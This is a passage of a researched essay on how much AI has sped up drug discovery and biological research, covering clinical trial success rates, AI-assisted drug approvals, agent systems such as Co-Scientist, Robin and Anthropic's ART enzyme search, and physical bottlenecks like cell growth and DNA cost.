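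More recent figures look better. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a Phase 2 success rate of 45% for AI companies and 29% for the whole industry, but notes that the clinical data are limited. The size of the advantage depends on the baseline. The FDA says that about 33% of drugs pass Phase 2, while Buntz describes 40% as the normal rate for conventional drugs, which would reduce the lead to five percentage points.

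AI may help more in Phase 1 than in Phase 2 because chemists have a lot of data on what makes a molecule safe and easy for the body to absorb, so they can design for those properties. In Phase 2, even a perfect molecule will fail if it acts on the wrong target. Some AI companies also choose targets that other drugs have already proved, or work on existing drugs, which would raise their success rates even without AI.

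If the better figures hold up, raising Phase 1 success from the FDA's typical 70% to 88%, and Phase 2 from 33% to 45%, would yield about 1.7 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates, assuming Phase 3 success didn't change. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the Phase 1 advantage might not last into later testing. One setback she cites is an ALS drug from Verge Genomics, which used AI to identify the drug's target but never got it past an early trial. Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug, and BenevolentAI's dermatitis treatment also failed.

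Investors' enthusiasm is poor evidence of whether the models work. PYMNTS counts $46 billion of investment and licensing deals in AI drug discovery in the first half of 2026. But *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) found that in several of the largest partnerships of 2025, the buyers paid only about 2% of the advertised sum up front, and the rest depends on the drugs succeeding.

### Has any regulator approved one?

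The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. China has approved a drug that its developers describe as AI-assisted. Whether any regulator has approved an AI-discovered drug therefore depends on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count as one.

| Drug | Condition | What the software did | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mprosevir | COVID-19 | Narrowed more than 100 promising molecules to nine | Conditional approval in China |
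| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Assessed more than 13,000 compounds, using physics simulation and machine learning | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Phase 3 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 |

According to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, Mprosevir's developers at Westlake University and its partners started with 49 billion compounds and used a chemical method, not AI, to find the first hundred or so. An AI model then cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine worked well in tests. The developers also used AI while improving the molecule.

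Finding the candidate and completing its trials took three and a half years. That is extremely fast, in large part because mild COVID is over within days or weeks, so doctors quickly learn whether a treatment works. Trials of a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's could not produce an answer that fast.

Zasocitinib has the best trial results in the table. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. But the research president of Nimbus, the company that discovered it, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein that an approved psoriasis drug already acts on. An approved drug also acts on GB-0895's target. In both cases, the software helped chemists make a better molecule for a target they already knew was worth pursuing.

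*AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotech investor's essay in The Century of Biology, calls the argument over labels unproductive. It is unproductive for someone waiting for a treatment, but it matters when people use these drugs as evidence for what AI can do, because improving a molecule for a known target is much easier than explaining a disease.

### What the drug companies say

Ricks, the Eli Lilly chief executive who doubted Amodei's timeline, told the journalist Derek Thompson in a February podcast interview that predicting protein structure, as AlphaFold does, was "one maybe 1,000th of the kind of problems we face in drug discovery" (*The Future of GLP-1 Drugs and AI Medicine*, 2026). *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Ricks thinks general language models are poor at chemistry and biology because they learned from human language. He expects progress to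 come from many more narrow models, each trained for one prediction problem.

Ricks's figure of a thousand problems was a rough impression. If it were accurate and the problems were equally large, drug companies would need about 900 tools as good as AlphaFold to get a tenfold speedup under Amdahl's law. Each tool would also need its own data. Ricks seems to recognize this, since he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that scientists may know only 10 to 15% of human biology and that the models won't be good until that figure is well above 50%. He said that getting there probably requires robots that run experiments around the clock to produce training data.

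His company, Lilly, would benefit if narrow models prevailed, because it holds decades of private data on its own compounds and offers other companies models trained on that data. He may still be right, and Lilly also uses AlphaFold.

Vertex, another American drug company, has beaten the usual odds, launching eight drugs since 2011. It is best known for its treatments for cystic fibrosis, a disease caused by faults in a single gene. In BioCentury's *Beating the odds by sticking to the serial strategy*, its chief scientist, the geneticist David Altshuler, discussed the role of AI and said that the fundamentals of picking targets had not changed. Vertex's success with cystic fibrosis supports his view, because its chemists knew which protein to repair before they looked for a molecule.

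### Which other tasks resemble protein folding?

AlphaFold's three advantages give a practical way to judge where specialized models are likely to work next.

| Task | Is there a large, clean database? | Is the output well defined? | How can scientists check the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict one protein's shape | Yes | Yes | Compare it with measured structures |
| Predict how a drug fits a protein | Partly; few examples for unfamiliar proteins | Yes | Measure the structure of the pair |
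| Design a protein that sticks to a target | Yes; it can learn from measured structures | Yes | Test it in a dish, in days or weeks |
| Predict what a DNA change does to a gene | Yes for well-studied cells, no for rare ones | Yes | Test it in cells |
| Predict whether a drug will harm the liver | No; good records cover only about a thousand drugs | Partly | Test it in animals, then in people |
| Choose the right target for a disease | Only where genetic data help | No | Wait for Phase 2 or later |
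| Predict whether a drug will help patients | No | Only after agreeing on what counts as help | Run clinical trials |

AI has already produced results on the tasks near the top, which happen early in drug development. The tasks near the bottom determine whether patients get a treatment that works. Trial records are poorer training data than the Protein Data Bank. The FDA has approved only about 2,000 new drugs in its history, and companies often don't publish the details of their failures. Even a complete record would not always show why a drug failed.

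Some tasks could move up the table if researchers collected the missing data. Jory Bell, an investor quoted in Transformer, says he tends to favor companies that have found a way to build a database in an area of biology that lacks one. This should work for properties that scientists can measure in cells thousands of times a week, but it can't work in the same way for survival after five years of treatment. More cell data might improve predictions of toxicity, for example, and several groups hope to use such data to simulate whole cells.

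Choosing targets is the most promising of the difficult tasks, because natural genetic differences already provide some of the evidence. Some people are born with a gene that works poorly or not at all. If they also get less heart disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may protect other people. The Century of Biology says that drugs with this kind of genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed. Databases now hold the genomes and medical records of hundreds of thousands of people, and a specialized model could search all of them. But people with the altered gene have had it since birth, while patients usually start treatment decades later in life, when the disease may already have done its damage. Doctors have to give the drug to patients to find out whether it still helps at that point.

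## What do general models and research agents add in biology so far?

A specialized model can search hundreds of thousands of genomes for a drug target, but someone first has to decide to look there. General models are trained on the literature of many fields, so they might suggest where to look, and agents might then carry out the search. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that a scientist's role can already shrink to little more than setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

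Biologists have tested the output of several such systems in the laboratory. In every case people also did some of the work, so the AI's contribution is what remains after subtracting theirs.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist runs on Google's Gemini language model and starts from a research goal that a scientist types in ordinary language. Some of its agents propose hypotheses and others criticize them. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in simulated debates and adjusts their scores after each debate, as chess ratings change after each game. Another agent rewrites the best ideas, and the cycle repeats. The agents can search the web and call on specialized AI models. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) found in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that access to search kept the system from inventing ideas that seemed new but were implausible.

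The main laboratory test of Co-Scientist was to find, among 2,300 approved drugs, some that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked five of its top 30 suggestions to test, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukemia cells in a dish. Doctors had already tried the most potent of these, the melanoma drug binimetinib, in patients whose leukemia had resisted other treatment, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but experiments on cell lines can't show whether that would help.

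In a harder round, the team asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukemia. It worked without expert feedback, though experts again picked three of its suggestions to test. Only one worked, an unapproved laboratory compound called KIRA6. It halved the growth of one type of leukemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the non-cancerous comparison cells needed 180. Gottweis and colleagues highlight this 18-fold gap as a possible margin of safety. But two of the other three leukemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would harm the comparison cells first.

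The team didn't report how many drugs would have worked if specialists had chosen them without AI, or if someone had picked cancer drugs at random. They also didn't compare Co-Scientist with a specialized tool for the same job, such as TxGNN. TxGNN, which Harvard researchers published in 2024, ranks nearly 8,000 drugs as possible treatments for about 17,000 diseases.

Google also asked experts to blindly rank the output of Co-Scientist and three general models on 11 research problems. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. Four equally good systems would each average 2.5, so its lead over the general models was small.

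### An answer that was already in the literature

In the most interesting test of Co-Scientist, the scientists already knew the answer. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread between species of bacteria. These pieces use tails from many different viruses to get into new hosts. Given only brief background, Co-Scientist took two days to produce a list of hypotheses with the same explanation at the top.

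New Scientist reported in 2025 that an earlier paper by Penadés's team, which Co-Scientist had access to, already contained an important clue about the tails. Penadés replied that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together. His account supports Amodei's belief that some discoveries can be made by connecting existing knowledge.

But Penadés had chosen a question he knew had a good answer, and he could recognize the right hypothesis because his laboratory had spent years testing it. A team given the same list without those results would have had to do the experiments to find out which hypothesis was right.

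In a third project, at Stanford, Co-Scientist suggested ways to treat liver scarring by changing how cells switch genes on and off. Experts selected three of the targets it proposed. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells, and one of those drugs, vorinostat, is already approved for a cancer. New Scientist quoted an outside researcher who said scientists already knew these drugs could reduce scarring, so the suggestions, like binimetinib, were sensible but less clearly new.

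### Robin: from papers to data and back

Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, also uses the results of experiments to decide what to try next. Its first project, released in 2025, was dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. The work went through several rounds:

1. Agents that search the literature proposed possible causes of the disease. Robin settled on helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do so.
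2. People tested a first batch of the drugs on cultured cells. An agent called Finch analyzed the measurements, and a compound that blocks a protein called ROCK came out best.
3. Robin proposed an experiment to find out which genes the compound affected. People ran it, and Finch's analysis pointed to a gene that helps cells to pump out fats.
4. Robin suggested more drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. It raised the cells' uptake of debris more than sevenfold.

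FutureHouse says the project took about two and a half months from the first idea to a finished paper. Robin produced hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses, while people handled the cells and wrote Finch's instructions for the different kinds of data. The system relied on language models and ordinary analysis software, and no specialized biology model like AlphaFold had a central role.

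FutureHouse presented ripasudil as a drug that nobody had proposed for dry macular degeneration. Other researchers had already linked ROCK to macular degeneration by 2015, so a specialist might have arrived at the same drug, though perhaps not in ten weeks. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sensibly limits what to conclude from tests like these. When candidates work in cells, the evidence supports the claim that AI suggested promising candidates under expert guidance, but not yet the claim that AI found a treatment.

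### The Virtual Lab: a general model that picks the tools

The agents in the Virtual Lab, built at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, made heavy use of specialized models. James Zou and his colleagues gave copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o different roles, such as immunologist, computational biologist and critic, and had them hold simulated meetings. The agents' task was to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the COVID virus.

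The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies instead of designing new ones. They wrote code that combined three established tools: a language model trained on protein sequences suggested changes, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each altered nanobody would sit on the virus, and the physics program Rosetta estimated how tightly it would bind. People made and tested 92 of the designs. Two bound better to one of the newer variants and still bound the original virus. Better binding is a first step, because a nanobody can bind a virus without stopping it from infecting cells.

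The human researcher wrote about 1% of the words exchanged during the project. But an experienced protein engineer would have known all three programs and could have linked them. The agents let people without that experience do this work, and probably sped it up, while the specialized tools supplied nearly all of the predictive power.

### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that it said its agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the result as the first from the biology laboratory the company had opened that spring.

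Biologists asked Claude to search for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, by looking for unfamiliar partner genes next to the gene for the enzyme. About 950 agents then searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 examples of the enzyme, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for closer study. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do this.

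According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* ("Claude went through billions of genetic records and found something in viruses"), one agent sent another to examine the DNA beside an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text, a string of A, C, G and T, and noticed a short sequence repeating at regular intervals, which nobody had asked it to look for. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, checked them against known systems and wrote a report for the human scientists, who named the system ART. Its enzyme was already known from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, but Anthropic says nobody had noticed the repeats or the partner gene.

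People did the laboratory work. They first reanalyzed RNA measurements that another group had published in 2022, and found that the repeats produced large amounts of small RNA during viral infection. They then put the repeats into *E. coli*, which also made the small RNAs (Perfil, *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, 2026). These tests show that the repeats are active, but not whether the enzyme works, what the system does, or whether anyone could use it to edit genes. ART is now about where CRISPR was between 1987 and 2005, when its repeats had been recorded but not explained.

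Amodei was more hopeful. On X he called ART "a molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism", though he told the UN Security Council the same day that the finding was preliminary.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same system. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his group had studied it for four years and shared its findings with Claude. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he put drafts of his dissertation and analyses into his private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he can't prove it did.

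Mestre offers two explanations. The model might have picked up information about his research in training, but he thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

The first explanation is technically possible, because Anthropic trains models on conversations from personal accounts when the users' settings allow it. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point to records of the agents' work that show Claude identifying the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about what happened during the search, but only a check of the training data could rule out that earlier training made the model more likely to find this region interesting.

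The evidence better supports the second explanation. People chose the type of enzyme and the database, and told the agents to look at neighboring genes. They already knew that these enzymes often sit beside genes for useful RNA, so this was a promising place to look. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Yoon came from Jennifer Doudna's laboratory. Finkelstein thinks such tools are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

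Even so, the agents had to decide for themselves what was odd about thousands of stretches of DNA. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls this a real shift from asking an AI to analyze a particular dataset. If the agents had no help from Mestre's work, they took 21 hours to notice something that a specialized group considered worth years of study. We can't count all four years as time saved, because nobody has said how much of that time the Copenhagen group spent spotting the repeats and how much it spent understanding them.

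Amodei said that a Stanford team had also independently described a similar but distinct system (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*). As with CRISPR, several groups were getting close at about the same time, so human scientists would probably have published something like ART soon without the agents.

### A tenfold claim without a drug

Anthropic has also claimed that one of its models would help researchers design drugs ten times faster than current methods. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi discuss the model and note that the company later withdrew it temporarily during a dispute with the federal government.

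They don't name a drug that the model designed or an experiment that compared design with and without it. The tenfold figure is therefore a company's estimate of how useful its tool could be, and much weaker evidence than the tests of Co-Scientist or Robin. Epstein and Niazi mainly object to applying the figure to the whole process, because AI does little to shorten testing in patients.

### Does advice help people at the bench?

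People did the bench work in all of these projects, so it matters whether a general model makes them better at it. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025. They wanted to know whether AI could help amateurs do dangerous biology, but their result also bears on ordinary laboratory work. The novices attempted standard laboratory tasks over several weeks. One group could use the language models of the time and the other only the internet.

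Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people against five, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but each of these differences could also be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.6.

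The trial is weak evidence about professional research, because experts already know how to handle cells and might use AI to plan, analyze or find mistakes. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. But the result suggests that good written advice doesn't quickly replace practice. If powerful AI had to direct large numbers of newly hired people at the bench, many would need training first.

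### Can general models tell which ideas will succeed?

A research organization that can run only a few experiments needs good ideas and a way to choose which ones to test. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how well models can make that choice. They turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight disciplines, into forecasting questions.

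The six models did best at choosing, from several options, the method that would lead to an advance. GPT-5.4, the strongest, was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models did much worse at predicting whether a described advance would happen at all. The best score was 52.6%, lower than the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". GPT-5.4 also expected advances to appear, on average, more than nine months later than they did. When the models had to propose their own method, graders found the proposals reasonably workable but not very similar to the methods that had succeeded. GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 out of 10 for similarity.

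One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of compound could strengthen the pain relief from the opioids morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the drugs' side effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 rated this unlikely because the claim was so new and narrow, but the researchers did show it. The model also chose the wrong mechanism from four options, though for reasons that a well-informed pharmacologist might give.

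This poor score seems to count against the idea that AI can direct research, but part of it may come from how the questions are written. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on whether advances would happen even for results published before its training data ended, which it could in principle have known about. A model that does equally badly on past and future results may be struggling less with prediction than with the small differences between the true and false versions of each question. Wu and colleagues also tested models older than the one Anthropic used for its enzyme search.

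The study still gives a reason to be careful with systems that rank their own ideas. Co-Scientist's tournament relies on a language model to judge which hypothesis is better. Cancer specialists then chose five drugs from its top 30, so the experiments can't show how well the tournament would have done alone. A fully autonomous laboratory would have no such specialists, and if it chose badly, it would waste its benches and equipment. Adding more agents would only produce more ideas to choose from.

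### Generality, autonomy and the skilled user

The best evidence for generality comes from the bacterial DNA case, where the answer required connecting several papers, and the enzyme search, where it required noticing something outside the task.

| Case | What generality added | What autonomy added | Could a skilled person with specialized tools have done it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leukemia drugs | Evidence about many drugs and cancers, read together | Little, since experts chose what to test | Probably; specialized tools already rank drugs for new uses |
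| Spread of bacterial DNA | A link between scattered findings | Two days of generating and ranking ideas | A well-read specialist could have; no specialized tool could have alone |
| Macular degeneration | One system for reading, planning and analysis | Fast analysis between rounds of experiments | Probably, but more slowly |
| Nanobodies | A choice of suitable tools and the code to link them | Most of the planning and programming | Yes |
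| ART enzymes | Attention to a pattern that no one had specified | A search through thousands of candidates | Yes, if someone had thought to look for repeats there |

The last row needs some qualification, because biologists have had software that finds repeated DNA since the 1990s, and running it on the DNA beside every known reverse transcriptase gene would probably have found ART. But Yoon and colleagues point out that such searches find only the features people specify in advance, which is why even systematic surveys usually end with an expert looking through the results by eye. Their agents examined the results at a scale no expert could match. Once a general model has found a useful new feature, a specialized program can search for it with far less computing power.

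The evidence for autonomy is weaker because in every case people limited or supplemented what the agents did. A better test would give the same biological question to three groups: experienced scientists with specialized tools, similar scientists who could also consult a general model, and agents working alone. Laboratory staff would then test the same number of suggestions from each group without knowing which group made them. If the second group matched the agents, most of the benefit would come from generality, and people could keep control of the decisions. Nobody has published such a comparison for biological discovery.

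For now, autonomy mainly adds throughput. If a scientist spends the first three months of a four-year project finding an unusual enzyme and the rest learning what it does, agents that found the enzyme overnight would shorten the project by about 6%. They could also search for a different enzyme family every night, so the number of projects worth starting could grow very quickly. People would still need to purify each enzyme, show that it works and find out what it does.

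## Can better thinking get around slow experiments and missing data?

Amodei accepts that even if an agent finds an enzyme overnight, months or years of experiments remain. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guesses at five things that limit what any amount of intelligence can achieve.

| Limit | His example | How intelligence might get around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another | New methods that get answers from cultured cells instead of live animals |
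| Need for data | Physicists have plenty of theories about particles but too few measurements to choose between them | Building the instruments that collect the data |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even an enormous computer can predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead | In biology, tools that change one part of a system precisely |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements, and people's reluctance to change their habits | Improving the trial system, or making trials less necessary |
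| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

He thinks the first three matter most in biology and are related. Cells are so complex that it is hard to isolate the effect of one change, so the data are noisy and scientists have to run more slow experiments. When he measured proteins as a researcher, his data didn't show which type of cell a protein came from, which part of the cell it was in, or whether the cell was about to divide.

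Amodei argues that these limits loosen with time. At first they hold intelligence back heavily, but over the years it "increasingly routes around" them. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order, and his forecast is his answer. But if AI only doubled the pace of biology for the first five years, it would have to raise the pace to 8 times normal in the next five to reach 50 years of progress over the decade, and to 18 times normal to reach a century.

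### McCarty's view from the laboratory bench

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the magazine Asimov Press, answered Amodei in November 2024. McCarty likes the vision but thinks many of biology's bottlenecks are physical, and he gives figures for them.

Almost every experiment in molecular biology begins with cloning, in which scientists copy a piece of DNA, paste it into a loop and put the loop into living cells. Each step takes from several hours to a day, so cloning can take up to a week. The cells then have to multiply. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, so one cell needs at least ten hours to become a billion. Human cells divide about once a day and would need a month.

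Cost is the other problem. One letter of DNA cost about $20 to make in 2000 and costs about $0.10 now, but the price has been flat or rising since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300. An AI system can design a thousand such proteins almost for free, but testing them would cost about $300,000 for the DNA alone.

McCarty thinks biologists can improve on these figures. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* divides every 9.4 minutes, so using it would cut the ten hours to less than five. Scientists could also clone DNA without cells or make it more cheaply. He writes that such problems don't "need" AI, although AI would probably help to solve them sooner.

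Amodei could reasonably claim these ideas for his side, since he wants virtual biologists to invent faster methods. He and McCarty mainly disagree about the order of events. McCarty thinks biologists must first make experiments faster and measurements better, because the data will be needed to train capable AI models of biology. Amodei expects powerful AI to come first and then improve the experiments. If developers can build it mostly from text and computer code, as they build today's language models, they wouldn't need McCarty's data first. But for the first few years, its experiments would still be limited by how fast cells grow now and how much DNA costs now.

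Some of the slowness comes from high prices rather than from nature. Asimov Press's *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* compares biology with electronics, where a hobbyist can build a home alarm in a weekend for less than $100. Fierce competition made electronic parts cheap, but patents and high profit margins give biology companies less reason to cut prices. An AI that invented a cheaper way to make DNA would help only if someone sold the DNA cheaply.

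Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. On the forum LessWrong, readers of his essay objected that he imagines AI staying only a little smarter than the best humans for a decade. One argued that humanlike robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Another asked how anyone could be sure that a bottleneck has no workaround when AI would put more thought into it than civilization has spent on any subject. Nobody can be sure, but a forecast with a deadline depends on workarounds existing and being quick enough to meet it.

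### Measuring a cell usually kills it

Biologists would like to watch a cell respond to a drug, but most of their detailed instruments can't show this. To find out which genes are active, they take a tissue apart, break the cells open and read the RNA inside, which destroys each cell and shows its state at only one moment.

This makes it hard to learn why some cancer cells survive treatment. Researchers want to know how the survivors differed from the others beforehand, but reading a cell before treatment destroys it, so they have to compare treated cells with different, untreated ones. According to Transformer, a biopsy has the same limitation because it captures some of a tumor's cells at one moment, while the tumor keeps growing and mutating.

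More snapshots of cells are easy to get. In an essay on biomedical progress, Markov Bio describes experiments that read 50,000 worm cells at once in 2017 and four million human cells in 2020. The lowest price for reading a billion letters of DNA fell from around $100 to nearly $1 between about 2010 and 2022. These advances came without powerful AI. But Markov Bio also argues that medicine hasn't accelerated to match, which counts against Amodei's premise that most of medicine follows once the tools exist.

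Some new methods read a cell's RNA without killing it. McCarty describes Live-seq, in which scientists use a tiny pipette to draw out about a trillionth of a liter of a cell's contents and read the RNA in it. Another group engineered cells to package and release some of their own RNA, which researchers can collect repeatedly. These inventions support Amodei's claim that ingenuity can remove a limit that looks fixed.

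Better thinking can't recover data that nobody recorded. Sam Rodriques, a founder of FutureHouse, the laboratory that built Robin, describes three problems with the biomedical literature in an essay quoted in *Language Models and future progress in biology* (2022). Biology is too varied to summarize in textbooks, some published results are wrong, and others are missing. AI could help with the first two problems by reading everything and noticing contradictions, but it can't do much about missing results. Transformer's writer, who trained as a neuroscientist, recorded surgical measurements in a lined notebook, and the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe doubts that anyone can clean up the piles of old data. If no one recorded the temperature or the age of the animals, someone has to run the experiment again.

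This problem is hardest in ageing research. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of a primate's lifespan. American scientists began two studies of low-calorie diets in rhesus monkeys in the late 1980s. More than twenty years later, the two teams disagreed about whether the diet helped the monkeys live longer, and they didn't publish a joint analysis until 2017. Studying ten times as many monkeys would have made the answer more certain, but the monkeys would still have taken decades to grow old. Amodei suggests looking for reliable chemical signs of ageing to measure instead of lifespan. Scientists would then have to check that those signs predict how long an animal lives.

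### Running more experiments at once

If individual experiments can't go faster, laboratories could run thousands of them at once. OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this with OpenAI's language model GPT-5 and published the results in February 2026.

GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots worked on making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method makes proteins in a mixture of cell parts and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and the robots combined the ingredients, kept them warm and measured how much protein they produced. GPT-5 then used the results to propose the next batch. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% compared with the best previous method, and the amount of protein per liter rose by 27%. R&D World gives the new cost as $422 per gram, so the old one was about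 $700. The extra protein alone would have cut the cost per gram by about 21%. The rest of the saving came from a mixture that was about a quarter cheaper per liter.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents autonomous laboratories as a way to remove the bottleneck of iteration, the repeated cycle of trying something and learning from the result. The laboratory it describes greatly increased throughput, but each cycle still took weeks. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 reactions in six months, and Blotnick, in *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement*, says they came in six rounds. That is about 6,000 reactions per round, which few scientists could manage by hand, but only one round a month.

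The task was also unusually convenient. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure it in moments, and there were no living cells to grow. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but says the limitations are significant. One obvious limitation is that the only target was a standard laboratory test protein, and a recipe that works for it may not work for a medicine.

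GPT-5's contribution is also unclear. Engineers have long used specialized programs to adjust recipes with many ingredients, and a fair comparison would give such a program the same robots and the same 36,000 reactions. If it did nearly as well, most of the result would be due to the robots.

Robots are still clumsy with ordinary laboratory work. According to *RoboCulture*, the machines that move liquids between dishes usually need a person to load the plates and replace the plastic tips. Its developers got around this with a robot arm and a camera, and their robot tended a yeast culture by itself for 15 hours. Another team, led by Manuel Leonetti and Rafael Gómez-Sjöberg, built a robot that moves cells to a new plate when they become crowded, a tedious job that people usually do by hand (*An open-source robotic system to perform cell culture tasks* (2026)).

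Both robots save labor and the time samples spend waiting for someone to come to work, but neither made cells grow faster. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week has 40, so a robot that never stops could do its share of the work about four times faster than one person. It would still have to wait for cells to divide. According to Transformer, machines able to handle wriggling newborn mice are years or decades away.

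Unexpected failures are a harder problem for robots than limited dexterity. When Rodriques ran a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, one of its projects kept failing. His team investigated for six months before finding that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket in a cell culture dish was interfering with an enzyme. McCarty quotes his conclusion that a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there. A robot following a fixed program would have repeated the experiment without finding the cause.

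Automated laboratories can also make errors without detecting them. In 2023 the developers of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists who reexamined the data argued that the lab had misidentified many of them and discovered nothing new.

These failures are the best reason to put a general agent in an automated laboratory. Working out that a gasket is to blame requires knowing some chemistry and how dishes are made, and being willing to question the equipment. No specialized model covers all of that. But the agent would also need cameras and sensors that can detect the film. For routine work, running more experiments mostly takes money, equipment and a fairly simple program to choose the next batch.

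General agents may already help with laboratory work other than the experiments themselves. A laboratory manager, commenting on the essay *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go*, claims to get two to three times as much done each week with an agent built on one of Anthropic's models. If this one person's estimate after two weeks is right, Amdahl's law implies that the agent sped up at least half of the manager's work, which must have included a lot of planning and paperwork.

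### Choosing fewer and better experiments

Amodei mentions in a footnote that AI could choose experiments better, learning enough from the first round to make the second more useful. He gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows the possible gain. Suppose 1,000 explanations for a result are equally likely. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. A perfectly designed experiment with a yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining explanations, so ten would be enough. Even a perfect intelligence would need about ten, unless it already knew enough biology to dismiss most of the explanations or could learn more than a yes or no from each experiment.

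Scientists have measured savings like this in real laboratories. In 2004 Ross King's group, which later built the robot Adam, tested a system that had to work out which yeast genes do which jobs in making certain amino acids. To reach the same accuracy, its method of choosing experiments cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest one, and a hundredth as much as picking at random. But it performed only about as well as people given the same task, so the hundredfold saving is a poor guide to what AI would add to a competent scientist's judgment.

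In 2016 Armaghan Naik, Robert Murphy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University let a program control robots and a microscope to learn how 48 chemicals change the location of 48 proteins inside cells. After testing 29% of the 2,304 combinations, the program could predict the results accurately.

Both systems were specialized, and neither used a language model. They worked because people had already defined the possible experiments and what counted as an answer. A general model might help earlier, by deciding which 48 chemicals are worth testing or suggesting an explanation that nobody had listed. Models have a mixed record at such judgments. GPT-5.4 was good at picking the method that led to an advance, but its predictions of whether an advance would happen were worse than always answering "no".

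Specialized models can also narrow the choices before an experiment starts. Most microbes don't grow in laboratories, and biologists often don't know why. McCarty describes a model from the nonprofit Cultivarium that uses a microbe's genome to predict the conditions it needs to grow. Its predictions were correct 92% of the time for oxygen and 73% of the time for the best temperature, so it could spare researchers many failed attempts.

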